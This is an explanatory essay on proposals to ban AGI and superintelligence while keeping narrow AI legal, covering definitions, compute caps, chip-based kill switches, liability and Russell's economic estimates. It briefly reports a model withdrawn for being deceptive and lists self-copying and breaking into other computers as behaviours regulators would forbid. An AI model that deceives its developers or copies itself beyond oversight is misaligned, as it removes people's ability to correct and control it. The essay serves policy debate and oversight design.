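# Banning general-purpose AI research while keeping narrow AI legal: enforcement and economic incentives

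## What would be banned and what would stay legal

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban the most general and most capable AI while leaving specialised AI legal. A hospital could still buy software that reads scans, and a car company could still train a driving system, but nobody could legally build a machine that matches or outdoes people at nearly every kind of mental work. Critics doubt that anyone can draw or police a line between the two kinds of AI, or that governments would keep to a ban with so much money at stake. Both objections depend on technical and legal details, starting with the definition of a general-purpose model.

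### How developers make a general-purpose model

General-purpose AI can competently do many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not build it for. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which drafts letters, translates and writes computer code. Policy writers call the most capable current models "frontier models", and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats them as a subset of general-purpose AI.

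The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a system. The system is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data. A language model predicts the next word, and after a mistake the training software adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 gives the example that "birthday" is the most likely word after "Happy". Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

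Post-training turns the raw model into a product. Developers train it further on sample conversations and reward the answers that human raters prefer; for mathematics and code, they can reward answers that a computer has checked. During inference, chips run the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a user's question. "Reasoning" models use far more computing for inference because they work through intermediate steps before answering. According to Bengio and colleagues, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and extra computing at inference, and less from model size alone. A rule that covered only pretraining would miss a growing share of that progress.

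This computing is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can perform 989 trillion a second in a common 16-bit format by running many in parallel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, contains a draft treaty that uses the chip as a unit, the "H100-equivalent". Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week at full speed to perform 10^22 operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. The same sixteen chips would need eight years for that, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of full speed, so developers of large models use thousands of chips at once.

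A narrow system does one task or works in one field. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, beat the world champion at the board game Go and can do nothing else. It has much the same components as a general-purpose system, including neural networks that learned by adjusting weights. The two kinds of system differ in what developers train them on and how far their abilities carry over to other work.

Some cases are much less clear than AlphaGo. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. Many people would instead call it a prime example of narrow AI. A developer can also make a specialised product for a hospital by training a general-purpose model further on a large collection of X-rays. That product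 still has a general-purpose model inside it.

### Generality and agency

A system's generality, or how many things it can do, is separate from its autonomy, or how independently it acts. An agent takes a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Tool AI serves ends that people set and does not pursue goals of its own; it may be narrow or fairly general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems separately on autonomy and generality, each from 0 to 5, and also rate their power over their surroundings and the complexity of their goals. The ratings are the two authors' own judgements of old systems, but they show how much a system's autonomy and generality can differ.

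| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 |

Most proposals try to keep both ChatGPT-3.5 and the Waymo car legal. A ban based only on generality would cover ChatGPT-3.5 before the Waymo car, while one based only on autonomy would cover the car first, because it drives through traffic without a human driver and the chatbot only responds to messages.

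Agency is also easy to add after a model is trained. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can get quite different ratings depending on the tools and software around it. Russell gave the senators the early example of Auto-GPT, a project that turned GPT-4 from a model that answered questions into a program that planned and carried out multi-step tasks without waiting for human input. So a regulator who examines a model on the day its training ends cannot be sure how independently it will act a month later.

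### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in ways that would matter in court. Russell's testimony defines it as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores each model from 0 to 100% on test batteries adapted from those psychologists use on people. That definition leaves out autonomy, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that it does not settle whether a system that performs only when prompted would count. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, reserves the term for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.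 The European Union's AI Act does not use the term and instead regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines by the breadth of tasks they can do.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It argues that human thinking is a poor standard for generality because it is not general in any meaningful way, and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. Although philosophers can accept such a definition, a prosecutor probably couldn't use it to prove that someone broke the ban.

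Superintelligence means AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but its exact definition also varies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The text that accompanies the statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses the phrase "essentially all". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity.

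The proposals therefore ban different things under similar names. The October 2025 statement concerns only superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also target superintelligence, but they want progress to stop earlier, before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research. In September 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which most researchers would call AGI.

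Whether current general-purpose models already match humans "across a broad range" depends a good deal on which tasks a regulator picks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast and are getting harder to measure. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its general-purpose model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous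 open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

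### Kinds of ban

Proposals also differ in how long the prohibition would last and whom it would cover. A permanent ban has no built-in end, a conditional prohibition ends when stated conditions are met, and a pause ends at a set date or event. A licensing regime allows an activity only for those a regulator has approved.

The bill from Sanders and Casar mixes several of these. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced other systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys them.

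The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That seems a fair reading, but the statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists agree, and the prohibition would stay in place indefinitely if they never did.

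Licensing can become a ban in the same way. In 2023 Russell proposed that providers should have to show that a system meets safety criteria before they deploy or sell it, and added that if they can't, "so be it". If no developer can currently meet the criteria, the licensing requirement would in effect be a ban. A pause may also depend on licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing a pause through licensing and export controls on chips, or through hardware that lets only authorised operators run very large clusters.

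A ban must also specify which activity it prohibits. Research is the search for better methods, training applies those methods to produce a model, deployment makes the model available, and use is what people then do with it. Russell's suggested ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings is a limit on use. A ban on deployment would apply a step earlier, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers also deploy systems internally. If the law covered only public release, a company could train a superintelligence and run it in its own offices.

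Scher and colleagues would intervene earlier in AI development, restricting both training and research. They reason that AI improves through both more computing and better methods, so if only computing were capped, better methods could still improve it. People could keep using existing models, and explicit exemptions would protect application-specific work such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, a government has to control every computer that might run it, which would be even more invasive.

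### What a partial ban needs

A partial ban can work only if lawmakers can define in law what it prohibits, there is a way to detect breaches, and the parties would rather comply than break it.

Russell told senators in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit "just those systems that present an existential risk", or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. No inspector can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence. Those limits are based largely on FLOP, which an inspector can estimate. The rule will therefore catch some harmless projects and may miss a dangerous one that needs little computing. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of AI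 may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers.

Hardware is easier to detect than software. Russell thought it "essentially impossible" to police the spread of software, but frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies make, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. A new idea for a training method leaves much less evidence. A partial ban also adds a difficulty that a total ban would not, because chips, data centres and engineers all stay in lawful work. A large data centre would be legal in itself, so an inspector who found one would still have to learn what its chips were being used for.

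Russell testified that every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He also put the value of general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars and compared it to a magnet whose pull grows as developers get closer. Scher and colleagues describe companies stuck in a race because each fears the others would continue without it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but expect it to appear once leaders take the risk of extinction seriously. That may be right, but a government that fears superintelligence and expects its rivals to cheat still has a reason to cheat first, so its willingness to keep the ban depends partly on how well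 everyone can detect breaches.

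## Stuart Russell's 2019 argument that a ban would fail

Russell (2019) made both objections to a ban himself in *Human Compatible*, four years before he testified to the Senate. The book is about how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than they are. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide to do. One answer is never to build such machines. Russell writes that if someone had only a general fear of superintelligence to go on, the one plausible response would be to ban the development and deployment of "general-purpose, human-level AI systems". He then explains why he doesn't expect that to happen.

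### The argument

The biggest obstacle to a ban is the money at stake. Russell values human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars, and expects the resulting momentum in corporate and government research to overwhelm any philosopher's objections.

A ban would also be hard to write. According to Russell, progress on general-purpose AI comes mainly from people solving mathematical problems on whiteboards in labs around the world. Legislators can't list the equations to forbid because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter, and Russell doubted that anyone could enforce such a list.

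Russell also says that work on "tool AI", by which he means specific, harmless applications such as game playing, medical diagnosis and travel planning, often produces techniques that apply far more widely. In his later Senate testimony, he describes how a draughts program learned in 1956 to beat its creator through what is now called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for good and bad behaviour. He describes that program as the ancestor of AlphaGo, and reinforcement learning was also the last stage in training ChatGPT. This is a problem for a partial ban in particular, because the law would protect the work that produces such techniques.

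Russell concluded that researchers, companies and governments were very unlikely to end progress in AI, and that if ending it were the only solution to the gorilla problem, the problem would stay unsolved. He admitted that, like most AI researchers, he recoiled at the idea of a ban. Much of the rest of the book is about his alternative, machines that are uncertain about what people want and so ask permission and let people switch them off. He therefore had little reason in 2019 to look very hard for a ban that might work.

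### Fields that held back

Scientists do sometimes stop research they consider dangerous. Russell recounts that in the early 1970s, biologists began to worry that splicing genes from one organism into another could endanger human health and the global ecosystem. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1973 and 1975, halted these experiments for a time, and then drew up safety guidelines that banned some of them, including those with toxin genes. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds nearly all basic medical research in the country, then turned the guidelines into its own rules.

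Russell takes this history, and the later restraint on editing human embryos, as evidence that people can choose not to pursue a field with "huge potential". But he argues that embryo editing is a specific procedure that needs special equipment and human subjects, in a branch of medicine that regulators already watched closely, and that general-purpose AI has none of those features. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* cites gene editing as one of Russell's obvious examples of people controlling research, but omits these differences.

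Nuclear technology was also more concentrated than AI research. According to Russell, the United States "held all the nuclear cards" after the Second World War. The International Atomic Energy Agency started work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such a body. By 2019 AI researchers were spread across universities and large companies in several countries. They shared their work at conferences, and almost none of them worked in secure national laboratories.

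Nuclear physics also shows why ideas are harder to police than laboratories. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. No inspector could have stopped him from having the idea, but turning it into a bomb took an enormous industrial effort, which was much easier to see. Turning an idea into a better AI model likewise requires training, which takes thousands of chips at the frontier. Russell's point about whiteboards is therefore a strong argument against a ban on ideas but a much weaker one against a ban on large training runs, at least until better methods make small runs dangerous.

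Russell was less concerned about imperfect enforcement when he discussed ordinary regulation. Later in the book he predicts that criminals and rogue states would evade rules on AI design, and notes that the world was already losing the fight against cybercrime, which cost about $600 billion a year. He says this is no reason to avoid regulation, since laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. The comparison is limited because a murder law remains largely effective even if some murderers escape, whereas a ban on superintelligence could fail completely the first time a developer evaded it. Even an imperfectly enforced ban might buy time, but Russell's 2019 argument leaves out that possibility.

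### Why nearly everyone would want it

Russell defines machines as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". The objective can be anything, such as helping patients recover, making a profit or winning a war. A machine that chooses better actions would therefore be useful to hospitals, companies and armies, whereas most products have only a few uses. A ban on general-purpose AI would have opponents in every industry and most government departments.

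Generality also makes things cheaper. In his 2020 lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell compared travelling to Australia in 1800, which would have cost a billion dollars, taken ten years and probably killed you, with making the trip in 2020, which cost $1,000 and took a day. Travellers no longer have to organise an expedition, because they can buy the trip as a service. Russell expects general-purpose AI to do the same for nearly everything, including building houses and training surgeons. Special-purpose systems such as driverless cars and automated mines don't have this advantage, because each one needs a huge engineering investment.

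Even so, Russell's main example of AI multiplying output is a narrow system. With driverless taxis, ten people might manage a thousand vehicles, so each person would produce a hundred times as much transport as before. Most of the proposed bans would leave that fleet legal. The economic cost of a partial ban is therefore the difference between what general-purpose AI could produce and what many narrow systems could produce. Russell doesn't estimate that difference.

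### The $13,500 trillion estimate

Russell estimates the total value of general-purpose AI by asking what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a "respectable" standard of living. He sets that standard, somewhat arbitrarily, at the 88th percentile in the United States, which was $100,000 a year in 2016. World output per person was $10,133, so total output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion. The target is generous because it requires $100,000 of output for every person, including children.

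Economists convert a stream of future income into a single sum by discounting it, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. At Russell's rate of 5%, a dollar a year from now is worth 1/1.05, or about 95 cents. If the extra income continues forever, the total is:

674/1.05 + 674/1.05² + 674/1.05³ + … = 674/0.05 = 13,480

This comes to roughly $13,500 trillion. A fund of that size earning 5% a year could pay out $674 trillion every year without shrinking.

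The calculation assumes the full gain arrives almost immediately. In a note, Russell gives lower values for a gradual rise over ten or twenty years. Delaying the whole gain by 30 years would divide the original sum by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, leaving about $3,100 trillion.

| When the extra output arrives | Present value, in trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| At once | 13,500 |
| Gradually over 10 years | 9,400 |
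| Gradually over 20 years | 6,800 |
| All at once, after a 30-year delay | 3,100 |

On these assumptions, a 30-year prohibition would cost more than $10,000 trillion, and even one year's delay would cost about $640 trillion, over eight times world output in 2016. The prize would be worth about $22,500 trillion at a 3% discount rate and about $6,700 trillion at 10%.

Russell calls the estimate a "ballpark figure", and he based the 14 quadrillion dollars that he later gave the senators on the same tenfold rise in output. He also mentions a much larger estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good valued human-level AI at a million times the contributions of the economist John Maynard Keynes, or about $2.2 million trillion in 2016 money, mainly because it might help humanity to survive. He later wondered whether the figure should be negative.

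### From a large prize to an inevitable one

The figure is a gain to the whole world, and no single developer would collect all of it, because a developer earns only what customers will pay and competition pushes that down. This does little to weaken the incentive to build, since 1% of the sum would still be $135 trillion. It matters more for governments, because if a system went out of control, most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company that made it. A government that counts everyone's losses could therefore sensibly refuse a gamble that the company's shareholders would accept.

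A huge theoretical value doesn't automatically attract matching investment. When the book came out, companies and countries were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, which Russell called "minuscule" compared with the potential value. Presumably most investors either didn't believe in that value or didn't expect to capture much of it. That has been changing, as we would expect from Russell's "magnet" argument. His 2023 testimony cites a report that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop AGI.

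The estimate also assumes that people stay in control. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, that if nobody manages the risks successfully, "there will be no benefits". His example is nuclear power, where the world added capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl disaster. An industry that wants the benefits therefore has its own reason to avoid a catastrophe, although a company racing its competitors may not act on that reason.

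Once the chance of keeping control is included, the estimate can support a delay. Waiting ten years divides the value of the prize by about 1.6. If the chance of keeping control were 50% today, the wait would pay for itself in money terms if it raised that chance above 81%. A 30-year wait would have to make keeping control more than four times as likely, which is possible only if the chance today is below about 23%. In these calculations, failure means only losing the prize. If failure could mean human extinction, as Russell fears, a much smaller improvement in the chance of keeping control would justify the delay.

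An economic gain this large makes a ban expensive and creates powerful opponents, but it doesn't make the technology inevitable. How much governments will give up depends on how likely they think a disaster is, which the $13,500 trillion figure doesn't account for.

### How Russell's position changed

In 2019 Russell wrote that nobody had yet come up with "any plausible form" for a regulation to curtail AI research. He also had no recommendations for governments on keeping control of AI. He thought a rule that systems must be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight because neither term had a precise meaning. There was also little demand for a ban at the time. Slate Star Codex closes its account of the debate chapter in Russell's book by joking that believers and sceptics about AI risk agreed on not trying to ban the research.

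By 2023 rapid progress had made Russell more pessimistic. In TIME's profile *Stuart Russell*, he says it feels "much more likely" that general-purpose AI will arrive before anyone works out how to make it safe. He joined that year's call for a six-month pause but stressed that it was not a ban on AI research, according to the World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development*. In July he told senators that he strongly disagreed with people who thought AI couldn't be regulated. He pointed out that regulators had succeeded with nuclear power, aviation and medicines, and that even sandwiches faced far more rules than AI.

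In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a Senate forum in December that further development towards AGI, with safety methods as weak as they then were, presented "an unacceptable risk". He repeated his call for proof of safety before release. Because "safe" was still too vague, he said developers could start by proving that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. Under his proposal, regulators would remove from the market any system that did any of these things. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

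These rules avoid much of the whiteboard problem because a regulator would judge what a finished system does, without having to decide which equations lead to general-purpose AI. But the rules would apply only at release, so they would miss research and any system a developer kept in-house.

In his July testimony, Russell describes a more ambitious idea that would also cover those systems. Computers could check each program before running it and reject any that lacked an authorised producer's digital signature or, better, a mathematical proof of safety. Russell describes this as a switch from running anything not known to be malicious to running only what is known to be safe. Ideas could then circulate freely, but the hardware would not run dangerous programs. He concedes that the switch would be a huge task for governments, industry and users. It would also do little about the computers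 people already own, and nobody yet knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network.

Since then he has mostly argued for restraint. Jin (2025) reports in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 he urged developers to put safety ahead of competing to build more advanced models. That October he signed the statement against superintelligence. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain. Legislators had therefore at least begun to offer the kind of proposal that Russell found missing in 2019.

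In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model that it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell said, "I think it's about time". He also said that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible, as The Information reported in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In 2019 he had offered safe design as the realistic alternative to a ban. If safe design turns out to be impossible, nobody will gain the $13,500 trillion, and the only way left to solve the gorilla problem is a ban, which he thought the world would never choose.

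## Anthony Aguirre's proposal to stop AGI and keep tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence but let companies keep building AI tools. His proposal is fairly detailed; in 2019, Russell knew of no plausible rule that would curtail AI research. Aguirre thinks AGI would take power away from whoever built it and replace workers wholesale, even if engineers learned to make it obedient, whereas tools would leave people in charge. The essay gives his own views, though he describes them as compatible with the Future of Life Institute's.

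### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and by intelligence he means how well a system does its tasks. In his view, only humans had all three to a high degree in March 2025, and the combination would let a machine replace a worker outright. His "full" AGI could do essentially all human cognitive work at the level of top experts, which no single person can do. Superintelligence would outperform even large groups of experts.

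Systems with one or two of these properties would stay legal, under rules that get stricter with each property. Many of the rules require a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
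| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Regulator approves a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only RT-4 is an outright ban. A company could legally build an AGI in RT-3 if a regulator approved its plans, but nobody yet knows how to give the guarantees that RT-3 requires, so for now the licensing requirement would ban these systems in practice.

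Aguirre rates several systems himself, and his definitions suggest where others would go.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Unclear | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Coding agent | Strong | Unclear | Strong | RT-2 or RT-3 |

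The self-driving car is hard to classify because "strong intelligence" means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. If the car drives as well as a professional driver, it moves up to RT-2, and its maker has to register it before training and pay for audits before launch. These requirements would inconvenience the company but wouldn't amount to a ban.

A coding agent is a more serious problem. It edits files, runs tests and fixes its own errors with little supervision, so it is clearly autonomous. A regulator who treats programming as one job would call it narrow and put it in RT-2, but the model inside it can usually also draft contracts and answer medical questions, which points to RT-3. Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" among the tools he wants to keep, which was easier to defend in early 2025. Now that a general-purpose model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis,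 it is hard to argue that the best of these models lack generality or intelligence.

Aguirre's proposal would regulate some game-playing programs more strictly than others, even though few people worry about either kind. He counts DeepMind's MuZero, which taught itself chess, Go and dozens of video games, as strongly general, so it would need registration and audits as an RT-2 system, while an ordinary chess engine would not.

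### Counting and capping computation

Besides the tiers, Aguirre proposes compute accounting, compute caps and strict liability. Accounting comes first because the caps depend on it. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second, which is about the full speed of a thousand H100s.

The counting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* cover more than the main training run. A company that trains an existing model further has to add the new computation to the old. If it trains a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total includes the large one's. Otherwise a developer could secretly train a very large model and sell a small copy as if it had taken little computation. However, trial models don't count if a person decided to discard them, so a lab could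 run many experiments, learn what works and report only the last one.

Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the rate cap, and would use up the total cap in just under four months. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the total cap, which he set higher than the computation used to train any model by March 2025. Current narrow systems are far below it. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, or one five-millionth of the cap.

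The total covers all the computation behind an output, including what a model uses after training. An agent that ran at the speed limit and kept building on its own earlier work would reach the limit on total computation within four months. But the count stops wherever a person has made "a significant change to the input", and Aguirre doesn't say how large a change is significant.

How much the speed limit allows depends on the model. Aguirre's rough figures imply that GPT-4 needed 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to write at the pace of human thought, so one system could run over 30,000 copies of it within the limit. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, used so much computation on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI that keeping pace with a person would have taken around 10^20 FLOP per second, the entire limit.

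### Liability for AGI

The caps alone would probably not stop AGI. Aguirre concedes that, unless they were quite low, someone could build an AGI able to cause acute harm without exceeding them. Safety standards would cover that case, but he worries about how long governments would take to write them, since the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. He therefore wants legislators to start with liability.

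Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so a company would pay for harm its system caused even if it had been careful. Under ordinary American law, a person harmed by a product often has to show that the company was at fault, but courts already apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full sum from any company involved, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous training to stop.

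Under a "safe harbour", a developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or by keeping its compute to a tenth of the caps or less. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose safer designs and not build full AGI until they could control it.

Liability might work for harms a company can pay for. But a disaster that killed millions of people would bankrupt any developer long before it had compensated the victims, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. The threat of prison may be a stronger deterrent, but not for an executive who sincerely believes the product is safe. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for risks on this scale, and he wants licensing to take over as soon as regulators are ready.

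### Why chips rather than research

Russell doubted that anyone could police mathematics done on whiteboards, and Aguirre mostly doesn't propose to. He would instead control the chips needed to build AI models, because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines used to make the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them.

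Chips can also help enforce the rules, much as a phone can lock itself after its owner reports it stolen. Aguirre suggests that each AI chip carry a secret cryptographic key and need regular permission from a "governor", who could shut down a model by withholding that permission. The chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. A governor could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The governor would need to see how much computation the chips did, but not the model or its data.

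Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version of the chip controls, but a robust version would need new chips. His plan starts with the US government asking companies to halt any training run above 10^27 FLOP, while warning other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. Registration and chip controls would come within about a year. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to change the caps.

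The proposal depends on the US and Chinese governments each deciding that they don't want superintelligence. Chip controls can reassure each government that the other isn't cheating, but they can't make either one want a deal. Aguirre acknowledges that outsiders have a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they badly want.

### How much value would remain

Aguirre answers the economic objection by arguing that people might lose "surprisingly little". Doctors and physicists could use superhuman narrow tools, and a developer could use half its computing budget for general training and half to make the model excellent in a few fields. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could drive 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without larger successors. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would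 take longer and calls this a real loss, but he says humanity can wait for the remaining benefits and "almost everyone" will still receive them. This reply seems too quick, since people who die of those diseases in the meantime will not benefit.

Even if he is right about society as a whole, companies may disagree. Aguirre says they are pursuing AGI to capture a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour. Customers who buy a tool that keeps people in charge must still pay those people, so its maker can probably charge less for it. He warns venture capitalists that AGI would eat their start-ups "as a snack". That is a good reason for most investors to support a ban, but not for those who own shares in the company that builds AGI.

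### The campaign from 2023 to 2026

The essay came two years after the Future of Life Institute first called for a halt, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The letter did not specify how to measure "more powerful". No leading lab paused, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

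The campaign did make concern about the risk more respectable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement acknowledging that AI could cause human extinction. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a weaker version of the register that Aguirre later proposed. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

The Future of Life Institute and its allies called for a ban on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Under the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would last until there is both scientific consensus on safety and public support.

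The statement leaves out AGI, compute caps and liability, which probably helped it attract people who agree on little else. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the newsletter came out and 134,000 by August 2026. But signing it does not necessarily mean agreeing to give up AGI, which attracts most of the commercial interest and raises the hardest questions of definition.

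The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. In Hardin's announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, restates this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that claim, because people can reject the status quo and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

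Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that a ban of this kind could give governments a monopoly on superintelligence. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he called this "the worst possible way" to build it. The statement doesn't propose a monopoly, and its prohibition would apply to governments too. Still, someone would eventually have to do the work that produces a scientific consensus. Aguirre also says he would endorse *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan that would put all frontier development under a single international body, so Ball's worry isn't far-fetched.

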